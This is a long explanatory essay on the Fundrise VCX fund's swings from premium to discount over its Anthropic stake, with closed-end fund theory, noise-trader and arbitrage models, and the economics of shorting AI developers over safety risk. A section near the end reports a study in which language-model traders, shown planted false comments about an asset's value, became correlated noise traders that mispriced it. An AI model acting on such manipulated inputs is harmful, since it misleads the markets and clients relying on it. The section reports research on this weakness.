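The fund sold no new shares when it listed. Renaissance Capital, which tracks new listings, records a first-day gain of 143.7%, so the shares closed near $76. On 24 March they rose 36% to $261.80, which TradingPedia's *VCX Jumps as Investors Back Anthropic’s Claude Fund* (2026) links to a new tool that let Claude carry out tasks on a user's computer. The $69 rise was 22 times the marked value of the Anthropic stake behind each share. Good news about one product could not have raised the stake's value that much.

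The shares reached $575 the next day. On 26 March Citron Research, a firm that bets against shares and publishes its reasons, announced that it was shorting VCX and called the case "simple math". The shares closed 31% lower, at $262, according to Bloomberg's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026), and lost another 34% the day after. By 17 April they were down to $84.47, according to Stock Analysis' *Fundrise Growth Tech Fund, LLC (VCX)*, but Financial Samurai notes that they passed $250 again in May.

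In July Fundrise brought the end of the lock-up forward from 14 September to 13 August. More than 100,000 investors would then be free to sell, and many of them had bought at prices close to NAV long before the listing. *We said a supply wall was coming* (Jorge, 2026) reports that on 14 August traders exchanged 3.86 million shares, 2.7 times the previous daily record, and the price fell to a new low of $28.71. On the next trading day it rose 19% to $41. The extra shares came to market as Jorge had predicted, but the premium widened from 68% to 116%, when he had expected it to shrink. He suggested that short sellers might have been buying shares back, but admitted that he could not prove it.

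The premium disappeared in the autumn. On the morning of 19 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began to trade, VCX was down 8.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). Anthropic, the fund's largest holding, gained that day, but by the following day VCX was at $14.30, 34% below its June NAV.

### What Anthropic would have to be worth

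Reporters and investors often turn a fund's share price into an implied value for its most famous holding. Let P be the share price, N the NAV and w the fraction of NAV in Anthropic. If every other holding is worth exactly its mark, then

implied value of Anthropic / its mark = (P − (1 − w) × N) / (w × N).

On 26 March P was $262 and N was $18.97. Anthropic made up 21% of NAV, so the fund's stake in it was marked at $3.98 per share and the rest of the fund at $14.99. The formula gives (262 − 14.99) / 3.98, or about 62 times the mark. The mark came from a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so the fund's price implied a value of almost $24 trillion. Traders in the perpetual on Anthropic had valued the company at about $550 billion a few weeks earlier.

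The weight of 21% is slightly too high for this purpose. Fundrise's published figure of 20.7% was Anthropic's share of the start-up holdings, but NAV also includes the fund's cash, bonds and a loan, worth about $136 million in total. Anthropic was 16.5% of NAV, and using that weight raises the multiple from 62 to 79.

| Per VCX share | 26 March | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $262.00 | $14.30 |
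| Anthropic at its mark | $3.13 | $4.85 |
| Everything else at its mark | $15.84 | $16.85 |
| Left for Anthropic | $246.16 | −$2.55 |
| Implied multiple of the mark | 79 | −0.5 |

In November the same formula gives Anthropic a negative value. A share with limited liability can't be worth less than zero, so the assumption that everything else in the fund was worth its mark must be wrong. Financial Samurai instead spreads the discount evenly over all holdings and concludes that a VCX price of $14 values Anthropic at about $623 billion. But investors on Nasdaq were valuing the company at about $1.6 trillion at the time, so this figure does not measure their opinion of Anthropic either.

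Anthropic's public share price allows a better estimate of VCX's NAV. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, counting stock options. About $120 billion of that was money raised from new shares, so the existing shares were worth $1.38 trillion, or 1.43 times the $965 billion mark. By 20 November the share price had risen another 7%, which raised the multiple to 1.53. VCX's stake was then worth about $7.42 per fund share instead of $4.85. That increases the estimated NAV to $24.27 and widens the discount from 34% to 41%. The estimate assumes that the fund had neither sold more of its stake nor issued new shares since June.

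If buyers of VCX valued the Anthropic stake in full, they were paying $6.88 per share for everything else, which the fund had marked at $16.85. About a fifth of the fund, or $4.34 per share, was in cash and bonds. That left $2.54 for start-ups marked at $12.51, a discount of 80%. Investors who thought OpenAI, Databricks and SpaceX were worth a fifth of their marks would have been far more pessimistic than the rest of the market, since SpaceX was already listed and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Most of the discount therefore probably reflected the fund rather than the companies.

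### Destiny Tech100 and Robinhood's fund

Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund with a large stake in SpaceX, had gone through a similar boom two years earlier. After its listing in spring 2024, it traded as high as $105 when its NAV was below $5 a share, according to Ji. By March 2026 the NAV had risen to $19.97 and the share price was $29.35. Someone who bought at the top had lost 72%, even though the holdings behind each share had at least quadrupled in value.

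By 19 November this fund also traded at a discount. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) relays a post on X by an investor who had bought at $24.26. According to him, the fund had 21% of its assets in Anthropic, 13% in OpenAI and 40% in cash. If he was right, the NAV was about $37 a share, of which $15 was cash, and buyers were paying $9 for private stakes marked at $22.

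The broker Robinhood sold shares in its fund, Robinhood Ventures Fund I, at $25 in early March 2026. They traded below that price for most of the month, jumped to $35 on the day VCX peaked and fell to $28.61 two days later, according to Bloomberg. General enthusiasm for private technology companies explains this timing more easily than news about each fund's holdings.

### The closed-end fund puzzle

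Economists had noticed the same behaviour in funds whose NAV is easy to calculate every day because they own listed shares. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991) described a typical life cycle in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle*. New funds start at a premium of almost 10% and fall to an average discount of more than 10% within about 120 days. The discount then varies widely, and it shrinks when the fund announces that it will close or let investors redeem their shares at NAV. VCX went through the first stages of this cycle on a much larger scale.

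One proposed explanation is that the discount depends on the mood of individual investors, who own most of these funds. The price rises when they are optimistic and falls when they are pessimistic. Professional investors could trade against them, but want a discount as compensation for the risk that the mood will be worse when they need to sell.

Several patterns fit this theory. Discounts on funds with different managers and portfolios tended to rise and fall together. Promoters launched new funds mainly when existing ones were selling well. Discounts also narrowed in months when the shares of small companies did well, and individuals own a large part of those companies too. Chen, Kan and Miller (1993) argued that this last pattern was weak outside particular periods, so it is less certain than the others.

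The rival explanations hold that investors have good reasons to pay less than NAV:

- **Fees.** VCX charges 1.85% of its assets per year. Over ten years this takes 17% of a holding's value, and an investor would have to wait about 28 years for fees to justify a 41% discount. The shareholders approved this fee before the listing, so it cannot explain why the same fund had a premium of 116% in August.
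- **Taxes.** A new investor may have to pay tax on gains that the fund made before they bought. Malkiel calculated in 1977 that this could justify a discount of at most about 6% for funds of listed shares. The effect could be larger for a fund whose Anthropic stake has risen several times over, but it too existed in August.
- **Illiquidity.** A fund may be unable to sell a holding at its mark. This was a weak explanation for funds that owned widely traded shares and still had discounts. It is much stronger for VCX, whose private stakes can be hard to sell. Even the Anthropic stake may be under the lock-up that covers most early holders.

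Illiquid holdings can also justify a premium. Cherkes, Sagi and Stanton (2009) argue in *A Liquidity-Based Theory of Closed-End Funds* that investors will pay extra for shares they can sell at any time when the underlying assets are hard to trade. The fund should trade at a premium if this benefit exceeds the manager's fees. On this theory, Anthropic's listing should have lowered VCX's premium, because investors no longer needed the fund to buy Anthropic. Financial Samurai likewise believes that people sold VCX to buy Anthropic directly. This would explain the end of a premium better than a 41% discount, since a fund that lost its liquidity advantage should trade below NAV only by the cost of its fees.

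#### Why traders left the gap open

Pontiff (1996), in *Costly Arbitrage*, examined which closed-end funds trade furthest from NAV, above or below it. The gaps were larger for small funds, for funds that paid small dividends or held portfolios that were hard to replicate, and when interest rates were high. Each of these makes it more expensive to bet on the gap closing. Dividends help because they pay out some of the fund's assets at full value, so a trader in a fund that pays little depends more on the share price.

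VCX is an extreme case on most of these measures. Its holdings are mainly private, and Stock Analysis lists a yearly dividend of only 17 cents per share. To bet against the November discount, a trader would have bought VCX at $14.30 and hedged by shorting the holdings. But Anthropic's shares were hard to borrow, and Databricks had no listed shares.

With a perfect hedge, the trader would gain 52% if the price rose to the June NAV. Spread over ten years, that is 4.3% per year, or about 2.3% after the fund's fees, while Treasury bills pay 4%. If we ignore any interest on the short sales, the trade beats bills only if the discount closes within about seven years, and nothing forces it to close.

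### The fund as its own arbitrageur

The fund itself can profit from a premium by selling new shares above NAV, which doesn't require borrowing shares or finding a hedge. On 9 September, when VCX was trading in the mid-$30s, the fund announced that it might sell up to $1 billion of new shares through the bank Jefferies. The bank could keep up to 3% of the proceeds as commission, and the fund could not sell below NAV plus that commission.

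Suppose the fund sold the whole amount at $35:

1. It issues 28.6 million new shares and receives $970 million after commission.
2. Its existing 35.8 million shares have $777 million of assets behind them, at $21.70 each.
3. Together, 64.4 million shares now have $1,747 million behind them, or $27.14 each.

Financial Samurai puts the new NAV at $28.50, which is too high for this number of shares. Existing holders still gain 25% at the expense of the new buyers, who pay $35 for assets worth $27.14.

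This is close to textbook arbitrage, because the fund sells shares for $35 that cost it much less to provide. A short seller can also sell at $35, but needs more margin whenever the price rises. Someone who shorted VCX at $84 in April would have seen it trade above $250 in May. The fund creates the shares it sells, so no lender can demand them back. If the price triples the next day, the fund has missed the chance to sell for more, but it doesn't owe anyone anything.

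The fund can also keep selling shares for as long as the premium lasts, and the extra supply should lower the premium, but the process is slow. The announcement came more than five months after the peak. At the peak, selling one million shares at $262 would have raised NAV by about a third. If the fund limited its sales to a tenth of the record daily volume, it would need 74 trading days to sell 28.6 million shares.

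Fundrise's other funds also owned VCX, and they began selling earlier. In April one of them filed a notice that it planned to sell 1.35 million shares, according to Equibles. The notice does not prove the sale took place, but Jorge's newsletter, CrowdfundedWealth, reports that sales by these funds had continued since June and that Fundrise had disclosed them properly. These funds already owned their shares, so they could not be squeezed either.

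When its shares trade at a discount, the fund can buy them back. Spending $100 million at $14.30 a share would retire about 7 million shares and raise NAV per share from $21.70 to $23.50, if the fund's holdings are valued correctly. But the fund would have to use most of its cash and bonds or sell private stakes. The manager also has less reason to buy back shares than to issue them, because its fee grows with the fund's assets and a buyback shrinks them. The fund is therefore more likely to correct a price that is too high than one that is too low.

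### How much of a move could be about safety?

If the premium or discount stays the same, a loss at a developer lowers the fund's price only in proportion to the developer's share of the fund's NAV. Anthropic was 22% of NAV in June, so an incident that cut its value by 10% should have lowered VCX by 2.2%. With the stake valued at Anthropic's public price in November, its share was 31% and the fall would have been 3.1%. OpenAI was about 10% of the fund, so the same loss there would have lowered VCX by only 1%. Effects of 1% to 3% would be hard to detect in VCX's price, which fell 8.6% on the morning of Anthropic's listing and rose 19% on one day in August.

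The size of the stake also limits how far news about a developer should move the fund's price. On 26 March, Anthropic was 16.5% of NAV, so even if news had made its shares worthless, VCX should have fallen by only 16.5%. It fell 31%, although nothing had happened to Anthropic. The trigger seems to have been Citron's report about the premium.

VCX lost 65% between 17 August and 20 November. At least half of that fall, and probably all of it, must have come from the change from premium to discount. If both Anthropic and OpenAI had become worthless and the premium had not changed, VCX would have fallen by only about a third, and Anthropic in fact listed at well above the fund's mark. This fall is easier to mistake for a judgement on safety because the period began the day before OpenAI announced its training pause and included the wider pause in September.

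Fear of AI accidents could have contributed to that change by making small investors less keen on AI funds in general. The end of the lock-up, the plan to issue shares, Anthropic's listing and the worldwide sell-off in November would have pushed the price in the same direction, so investors cannot tell from the fund's price how much each factor contributed. They no longer need the fund's price to assess Anthropic, because its own shares now trade every day. OpenAI is still private, but it makes up a tenth of the portfolio, so losing half its value would move VCX by only 5%.

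## Noise-trader risk: why a correct bet can be too risky to place

Noise-trader risk is the risk that a wrong price will move even further from an asset's true value before anyone corrects it. A trader who shorted VCX at its first-day close of about $76 was right that the price was far above the value of the fund's assets. Six days later the shares reached $575, and the trader's loss was more than six times the sum shorted. If informed traders fear this risk enough, they will bet too little to correct the price, even when they are certain of the true value.

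De Long, Shleifer and colleagues presented the standard model of this risk in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), responding to a 1953 argument by the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman thought that people who push prices away from fundamental value must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually stop affecting prices.

### Two assets with identical payments

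In the model, noise traders are the only reason a price can be wrong. Its two assets each pay the same certain income, r, every year forever. Anyone can turn a unit of the safe asset into $1 of goods and back again, so its price is always 1. The risky asset also has a fundamental value of 1, but its supply is fixed at one unit and it can't be converted into anything else, so an owner who wants to get rid of it has to sell it to someone.

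Investors buy when young, sell everything a year later to the next generation and spend the proceeds. Informed investors forecast next year's price correctly on average. Noise traders all expect a price that is too high or too low by the same error e. This error varies from year to year around an average m, with a standard deviation s. Informed investors know this year's error but cannot predict next year's.

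All investors want high expected wealth and dislike variance, and their risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly they dislike it. They choose to hold an amount of the risky asset equal to the gain they expect over the safe asset, divided by 2γ times the variance of next year's price. If next year's price were certain, informed investors would trade as much as it took to bring the price to 1. Because next year's price depends on the mood of the next noise traders, informed investors stop earlier.

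### The price equation

Let n be the fraction of investors who are noise traders. Setting total demand equal to the single unit available gives the price:

P = 1 + n(e − m)/(1 + r) + nm/r − 2γn²s²/(r(1 + r)²)

- **Fundamental value** is the 1 at the start.
- **Today's error**, n(e − m)/(1 + r), raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual and lowers it when they are less so. It averages zero.
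- **The average error**, nm/r, is divided by the interest rate because today's buyers expect to resell to optimists, who expect to resell to other optimists. A small yearly error therefore has a large effect on the price.
- **The discount for risk**, the last term, is what investors demand for not knowing next year's error.

Suppose r is 5%, half the investors are noise traders, γ is 1, and their average error is zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The discount is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.04 / (0.05 × 1.1025), or about 0.36. In an average year the price is therefore about 0.64, even though everyone who understands the asset knows it is worth 1.

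| Average error | Today's error | Effect of today's error | Effect of average error | Discount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.36 | 1.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.36 | 1.23 |

At a price of 0.64, a unit earns an informed buyer an average of 0.018 more per year than the same money in the safe asset. But the resale price has a standard deviation of 0.095, so the buyer does worse than the safe asset in about 42% of years. A second unit would add another 0.018 of expected gain but raise the penalty for risk by 0.027.

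An average optimism of only 0.05 adds 0.5 to the price and turns the discount into a lasting premium of 14%. In response, the informed investors sell short about 0.38 units each in an average year. Their expected gain is 0.007 per unit, but they lose money in about 47% of years. They cannot rely on the price coming back to 1, because each new generation of noise traders is on average as optimistic as the last, so the price keeps returning to 1.14.

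These figures are only illustrations. Halving the standard deviation of the error cuts the discount from 0.36 to 0.09, and raising γ to 3 with an average error of zero gives a negative price, which no share can have. The model explains why a gap can last but does not predict the size of any actual gap.

### Can noise traders earn more than informed ones?

Friedman's argument fails in some versions of the model, because noise traders can earn more on average than informed investors. If noise traders are usually optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the extra return it pays for its risk. Their unpredictability increases that return by deterring informed investors. But their optimism also raises the price they pay, and they buy most when other noise traders are buying too, both of which reduce their returns.

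De Long and colleagues show that noise traders earn higher average returns than rational investors only if they are moderately optimistic and the asset is on average priced below its fundamental value. Even then, they bear so much risk that they are worse off by the model's measure of welfare. For noise traders to earn more in the worked example, risk aversion (γ) would have to be above 11 instead of 1, and average optimism would have to exceed 0.4 to keep the average price above zero. If optimists have pushed AI shares above their fundamental value, the model implies that the optimists lose money on average to anyone who shorts the shares.

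Losing money doesn't necessarily drive noise traders out of the market. In De Long and colleagues' model, they never disappear if new investors copy whichever strategy recently earned more and the asset's income is uncertain. They dwindle to almost nothing if new investors also consider the risk taken to earn those returns. But De Long and colleagues think many people mistake lucky risk-taking for skill, and that new noise traders may keep arriving anyway.

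### Do the assumptions fit AI developers?

The most important assumption is that informed investors must sell after one period. De Long and colleagues compare this to pension funds that review their money managers every three years. A trader who could hold the risky asset for ten years would collect ten years of extra income but face the resale risk only once. In the worked example, holding for ten years cuts the chance of doing worse than the safe asset from 42% to about 3%. Someone who never had to sell could short the safe asset at 1, buy the risky one at 0.64 and keep the difference, because the income from the risky asset would always cover the income owed on the safe one.

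But a long horizon helps less when noise traders' errors persist. In the worked example, noise traders form a new opinion every year. If nine-tenths of each year's error carried over to the next, with the same overall spread of errors, the price would vary seven times as much. Five years is a long time for a fund manager to wait out a boom in AI shares when clients check the results every quarter.

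Noise-trader risk arises in the model even though its two assets are perfect substitutes that pay exactly the same. A trader whose asset has no close substitute also bears fundamental risk. Someone who shorts Anthropic and buys Google as a hedge can lose money because Anthropic signs a large customer, even if sentiment doesn't change. In the model, uncertainty about the asset's income adds to the discount and makes informed investors trade less.

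The model also assumes that noise traders make similar errors. If they made unrelated mistakes about thousands of small companies, an informed trader could bet against all those mistakes at once and the risks would largely cancel. But a trader who thinks investors underprice safety risk has only a few developers to short, and enthusiasm for AI tends to lift them together, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

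The model's assumption that informed traders know who is mistaken is less reasonable. While the fund manager Dan Niles was looking for Anthropic shares to short around the listing, Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK bought $90.8 million of them, according to Dina. Asianet Newsable quotes Niles comparing Anthropic with chipmakers priced at twice their past year's earnings. Niles and Wood are both professionals, and a trader who is unsure which side is wrong should bet even less than the model implies.

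### Shorting a developer over safety

Suppose a trader correctly believes that a developer has a 5% chance per year of an accident that would destroy 80% of its value, while other investors put the chance at zero. The expected gain from shorting the shares is 5% × 80%, or 4% per year.

This gain is relative to other shares of similar risk, so the trader has to buy those as a hedge. If investors demand a 10% return but ignore the accident, the shares return 6% a year on average once the accident is included. A short seller who keeps the proceeds in Treasury bills at 4% would then lose 2% a year on average. Putting the proceeds in an index fund that returns 10% would instead produce an average gain of 4% a year, before the fee for borrowing the shares.

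Sentiment can wipe out years of that gain in a few days. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to AskTraders, and at $121.04 on 3 December. Someone who shorted them at the first price lost 48% in six trading days, equal to twelve years of expected gain. If Niles had found shares to borrow when they were up 30% on the first day, he would have been ahead by 24% on 24 November and behind by 12% on 3 December.

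If the daily standard deviation of the price settles at 3%, the yearly figure will be about 48%. De Long and colleagues' rule for the best holding shows how much this deters a trader with γ = 1:

1. The accident alone gives the position a standard deviation of 17% per year, because in most years nothing happens and occasionally the trader gains 80%. The trader would short shares worth 66% of their wealth.
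2. Adding price swings of 48% reduces the position to 8% of their wealth.

Traders with $10 billion between them would then short about $0.8 billion, or 0.05% of Anthropic's value on 3 December. Some of the swings reflect news about sales rather than sentiment, but these deter traders just as much.

The trader also has to wait. Even with a hazard of 5% per year, the chance of ten years without an accident is 60%. Most traders who estimated the hazard exactly right would therefore have no payout after a decade, and their clients could not tell them apart from traders who were wrong.

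They could profit sooner if other investors came to accept the danger. For the developer in the earlier valuation formula, with 6% growth and a required return of 10%, pricing in an expected loss of 4% per year cuts the value from 100 to 50. A short seller would gain 50% even if no accident happened. But the short seller would be betting on when other people will change their minds, which the informed investors in the model cannot predict.

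### Which corrective bets are most exposed?

An event contract held to resolution is the least exposed to noise-trader risk. Suppose "yes" trades at 30 cents and a trader knows that the true probability is 10%. The trader buys "no" for 70 cents, and enthusiasts then push "yes" to 60 cents. "No" is now worth only 40 cents, a paper loss of 43%. But "no" still pays 90 cents on average at resolution. Because the trader has paid in full, they can lose at most 70 cents, and noise traders can hurt them only if they have to sell early.

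| Corrective bet | When price must meet value | If the mistake grows first |
|---|---|---|
| "No" on an overpriced event contract, paid in full | At resolution | Paper loss, no larger than the stake |
| Short position in a developer's shares | No fixed date | Loss has no limit |
| Short position in a fund at a premium | Only if the fund closes or redeems its shares | Loss has no limit, and moods about both the fund and its holdings matter |
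| Fund bought at a discount, with its holdings shorted | Only if the fund closes or redeems its shares | Loss if the discount widens or the hedge is imperfect |

A fund adds a second source of noise, because sentiment about the fund can change separately from sentiment about the companies it owns. This risk can produce a discount even if noise traders are neutral about the fund on average, as the mood-based theory of fund discounts implies. De Long and colleagues give the example of the economist Burton Malkiel, who in 1973 recommended buying funds at discounts of 20–30%, on the condition that the discount did not widen. He dropped the recommendation from a later edition of his book, when discounts had shrunk but not disappeared, and restored it after they grew again.

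Event contracts can stay mispriced too. Rothschild and Pennock, in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, found that the prices of identical contracts on different exchanges often differed enough to earn a trader 1–5% after costs, sometimes for months and even when trading was heavy. Kedrosky, in *Kamala Harris, Prediction Markets, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, describes a 2024 price gap between PredictIt and Polymarket that traders noticed and found puzzling but did not close. PredictIt's cap on each trader's stake and the cost of locking up money until the election are more plausible reasons for such gaps than noise-trader risk, because a trader who holds both sides until resolution is not exposed to that risk.

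### A simulated manipulator

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one very rich trader, a "whale", always valued the contract at 60 cents, though it was worth about 50. The other 100 traders repeatedly received noisy but unbiased information about its true value.

The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to their money and to the gap between their valuation and the price. The market then settles at the average valuation, weighted by money, so

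price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error.

A whale who holds 40% of the money and is wrong by 10 cents moves the price by 4 cents. Well-informed traders profited from the whale's mistake. The price recovered more slowly when other traders were stubborn, and it swung back and forth when they copied the market price.

A 40% share of the money is out of reach in a presidential market, but a whale would need only $6,700 to reach it in a contract where other traders have put up $10,000. Large traders are sometimes right. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily moved Polymarket's odds, and Trump won.

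The simulation leaves out the risk that De Long and colleagues describe. Its traders value a contract by its final payout and ignore the price at which they could sell it earlier. This assumption suits an event contract held to resolution, but it makes the market look more robust than one where traders may need their money early. The result is therefore weak evidence about manipulation of a developer's shares.

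### Language models as traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of noise traders who placed random orders, then replaced some or all of them with language models. The true value of the market's single asset started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The models, two versions of Claude and one of Google's Gemini, saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value.

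The price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up more of the market. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was between 1.3 and 2.1, and the model that traded most aggressively on a given gap kept the price closest. The setup made accurate prices easier to reach, because the models could see roughly what the asset was worth and the random traders erred independently, so many of their mistakes cancelled. De Long and colleagues' noise traders, by contrast, all err together.

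In another experiment, Ross and colleagues showed every model eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the signal overstated the true value by 25–30%. The average gap then grew with the models' share of the market, to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 42% to 68% did, depending on the model, so the language models had become noise traders with a shared error. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

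Using several different models might not help much. In a separate test, seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, and the part of their behaviour not explained by the gap between price and value was correlated across models. Averaging their decisions would remove at most about half of the variance in this unexplained part, however many models were used. More capable models agreed more closely with one another, whether or not the same company had made them.

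In both simulations the researchers chose the true value and gave traders evidence about it. Investors have no unbiased signal of the yearly chance of a disaster at OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither result shows that real traders, human or artificial, would push a developer's share price towards one that correctly accounts for safety risk. The simulations also leave out clients, whose withdrawals can force a trader to close a position at a loss.

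## Forced early liquidation: why a correct bet can be closed at a loss

De Long and colleagues assumed that informed investors sell after one period. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why a trader who would rather wait may have to sell anyway. People who know a market well enough to spot a wrong price mostly trade with other people's money. If the price moves further from the correct one, their clients see a loss and may ask for their money back. A lender or an exchange can also demand money. Forced early liquidation means closing a position before it pays off to meet such a demand.

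Even near-textbook arbitrage carries this risk. Shleifer and Vishny imagine two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange there demands another DM5,000. The two prices must eventually meet, so the trader is certain to profit, but only if they can find the extra money.

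### A specialist with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny's model has three dates and one unit of a single asset. At date 3 everyone learns the fundamental value, V, and the price equals V. Noise traders undervalue the asset by S1 at date 1 and S2 at date 2, so they spend V − S1 and then V − S2 on it.

Specialists know V, but their clients do not. The specialists manage F1 dollars at date 1, invest D1 of them and keep the rest in cash. If the asset is still too cheap at date 2, they invest everything they then have, F2, because the price is certain to rise to V. Since there is only one unit to buy, its price equals the total amount that people spend on it:

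- p1 = V − S1 + D1
- p2 = V − S2 + F2

Between the two dates, the specialists' investment loses the fraction 1 − p2/p1 of its value. How much money they have left depends on the clients, whose sensitivity to losses is a:

F2 = F1 − a × D1 × (1 − p2/p1)

If a is 0, clients replace every dollar lost. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money, so the funds shrink only by the amount lost. If a is 1.2, they withdraw another 20 cents for each dollar lost.

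The price at date 2 depends on the funds, and the funds depend on the price. If the specialists invested everything at date 1, so that D1 = F1, solving the two equations together gives

p2 = (V − S2 + F1 − aF1) / (1 − aF1/p1).

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, V is 1, F1 and D1 are both 0.2, and the noise traders' error grows from 0.3 to 0.4. The price at date 1 is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90, and the specialists hold 0.2 / 0.90 = 0.222 units. The table adds a case with a = 2 to show stronger withdrawals.

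| What clients do after a loss | a | p2 | F2 | Units held at date 2 | Return from p2 to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 25% |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 30% |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost | 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 31% |
| Withdraw 1 dollar per dollar lost | 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 | 39% |

With constant funds, the specialists buy more as the asset gets cheaper, which is how people usually imagine arbitrage. At a = 1.2, they sell some of their holdings at 0.764, even though they know the asset will soon be worth 1. Each extra cent of pessimism at date 2 then lowers the price by 1.36 cents, because it also reduces the specialists' funds. At a = 3, clients would withdraw everything and the price would fall to 0.60, the same as without specialists.

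At a = 1.2, losses that nobody replaces lower the price from 0.800 to 0.771, and withdrawals lower it by less than another cent. Withdrawals have a much larger effect when clients are nervous or the specialists hold a larger share of the market.

### Why the money leaves at the worst time

The expected return is highest just after the specialists have lost the most. It is 11% at a price of 0.90 and 31% at 0.764. A client who knew V would add money at the lower price. But clients see only the loss, which could reflect the specialist's bad luck or lack of skill. Withdrawing can therefore be sensible for each client, even though the withdrawals keep the price wrong.

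Shleifer and Vishny cite research from the 1990s which found that investors withdraw money from mutual funds after poor results, and that flows into and out of these funds affect the prices of the shares they hold. This supports the mechanism, but most mutual funds don't bet against wrong prices, so it doesn't show how strongly investors react to losses in the funds that do. Shleifer and Vishny expect the reaction to be stronger for young funds than for those with a long record, so a new fund set up to bet on AI accidents would be among the most exposed.

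A specialist who foresees withdrawals or further losses has a reason to invest less at the start. Suppose the price at date 2 will fall to 0.764 with probability q and otherwise recover to 1. Ignoring withdrawals, a dollar invested at 0.90 grows to $1.11 by date 3 in both cases. A dollar held in cash stays at $1 if the price recovers, but if the price falls, it can be invested at 0.764 and grow to $1.31. Investing immediately is therefore 11 cents better if the price recovers and 20 cents worse if it falls. According to Shleifer and Vishny, specialists hold back cash once q exceeds about 35%.

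If q is 50%, the specialists invest 0.174 instead of 0.2, and the price at date 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.900, so it is less accurate even before anyone has lost money. But because they held money back, they have more left if pessimism deepens, and the price then falls only to 0.777.

In the model, client money can also help correct prices. If a wrong price corrects itself gradually, early gains attract new clients, who give the specialists more to invest and speed up the rest of the correction. Shleifer and Vishny therefore draw no general conclusion about whether client money makes prices more or less accurate. They make a stronger claim about extreme errors, when specialists have already invested everything and the price moves further against them.

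### A losing short position grows

The specialists in Shleifer and Vishny's model buy an asset that is too cheap. A trader who thinks investors underprice safety risk has to short an asset that is too expensive. A short position is harder to hold through losses because it becomes a larger part of the portfolio as it loses money, while a purchased asset becomes a smaller part.

Suppose a fund with $100 million shorted $20 million of Anthropic's shares at the 24 November closing price of $81.91. By 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04, the position had grown to $29.6 million and the fund had lost $9.6 million. If clients then withdrew the same amount, the fund would have $80.9 million left. To bring the short position back to a fifth of the fund, the manager would have to buy back $13.4 million of shares, or 45% of the position. This buying would push the price up further for reasons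 unrelated to how safe Anthropic's models are.

### Shorting VCX at $76

Even a trader with no clients to worry about must keep a short position small enough to withstand a large price rise, as the Fundrise Innovation Fund (VCX) shows. A trader who shorted it at the first-day close of about $76 had to keep the position open through the peak of $575 to profit from the fall to $14.30 eight months later.

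Let x be the value of the shares shorted at $76, as a fraction of the trader's capital, and let P be the current price. Suppose the broker requires the trader's remaining capital to be at least 30% of the current value of the borrowed shares. The trader keeps the position as long as

1 − x(P/76 − 1) ≥ 0.3 × x × P/76.

Solving for x gives

x ≤ 1 / (1.3 × P/76 − 1).

At P = 575, the largest possible position is 11.3% of capital. Buying the shares back at $14.30 would earn 81% on that position, or about 9% on the trader's capital, before borrowing fees.

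| Shares shorted, as a share of capital | Margin call at | Price reached by | Result if closed at the call | Result if held to $14.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $590 | Never | – | +9% |
| 25% | $292 | 25 March | −71% | +20% |
| 50% | $175 | 23 March | −65% | +41% |
| 100% | $117 | 20 March | −54% | +81% |

The date in the last row follows from Vincent's *Alternative Investing Report* (2026), which gives a close of $191.81 on 23 March after a 63% gain that day, so the previous close was about $118. A trader who had shorted shares worth their whole capital would have faced a margin call on the first trading day after placing the bet.

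The losses in the table assume the broker closes the whole position exactly at the trigger. In practice, brokers may close only part of it, or act too late when a share rises 50% in a day. At a share price of $380, a position of 25% of capital has lost all of the investor's capital.

The 30% requirement is also low for such a volatile share. If the broker demanded 100%, the safe position would shrink to 7% of capital and the gain to less than 6%. But $575 was an intraday peak, and the highest close that week was about $380. A broker who checked only closing prices would have allowed a position of 18%, with a gain of 15%. The trader could not have known any of these figures in advance. Someone who prepared for a peak of $1,000 would have shorted shares worth only 6% of their capital and earned 5%.

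#### The entry price mattered more than the argument

Citron Research announced its bet against VCX on 26 March, when the price was above $400. Jain (2026) reports in *Citron Shorts VCX, Calls On SEC To Investigate If Fundrise Is Paying* that Citron calculated the shares would be worth about $26 if the premium shrank to that of the rival fund Destiny Tech100. By 28 October the price was $24.31. After Citron's announcement, the price never exceeded the previous day's peak. Even a return to that peak would not have triggered a margin call for someone who had shorted at $400 with a position equal to their whole capital. The trader who had shorted at $76 for the same reason needed much more protection against a margin call.

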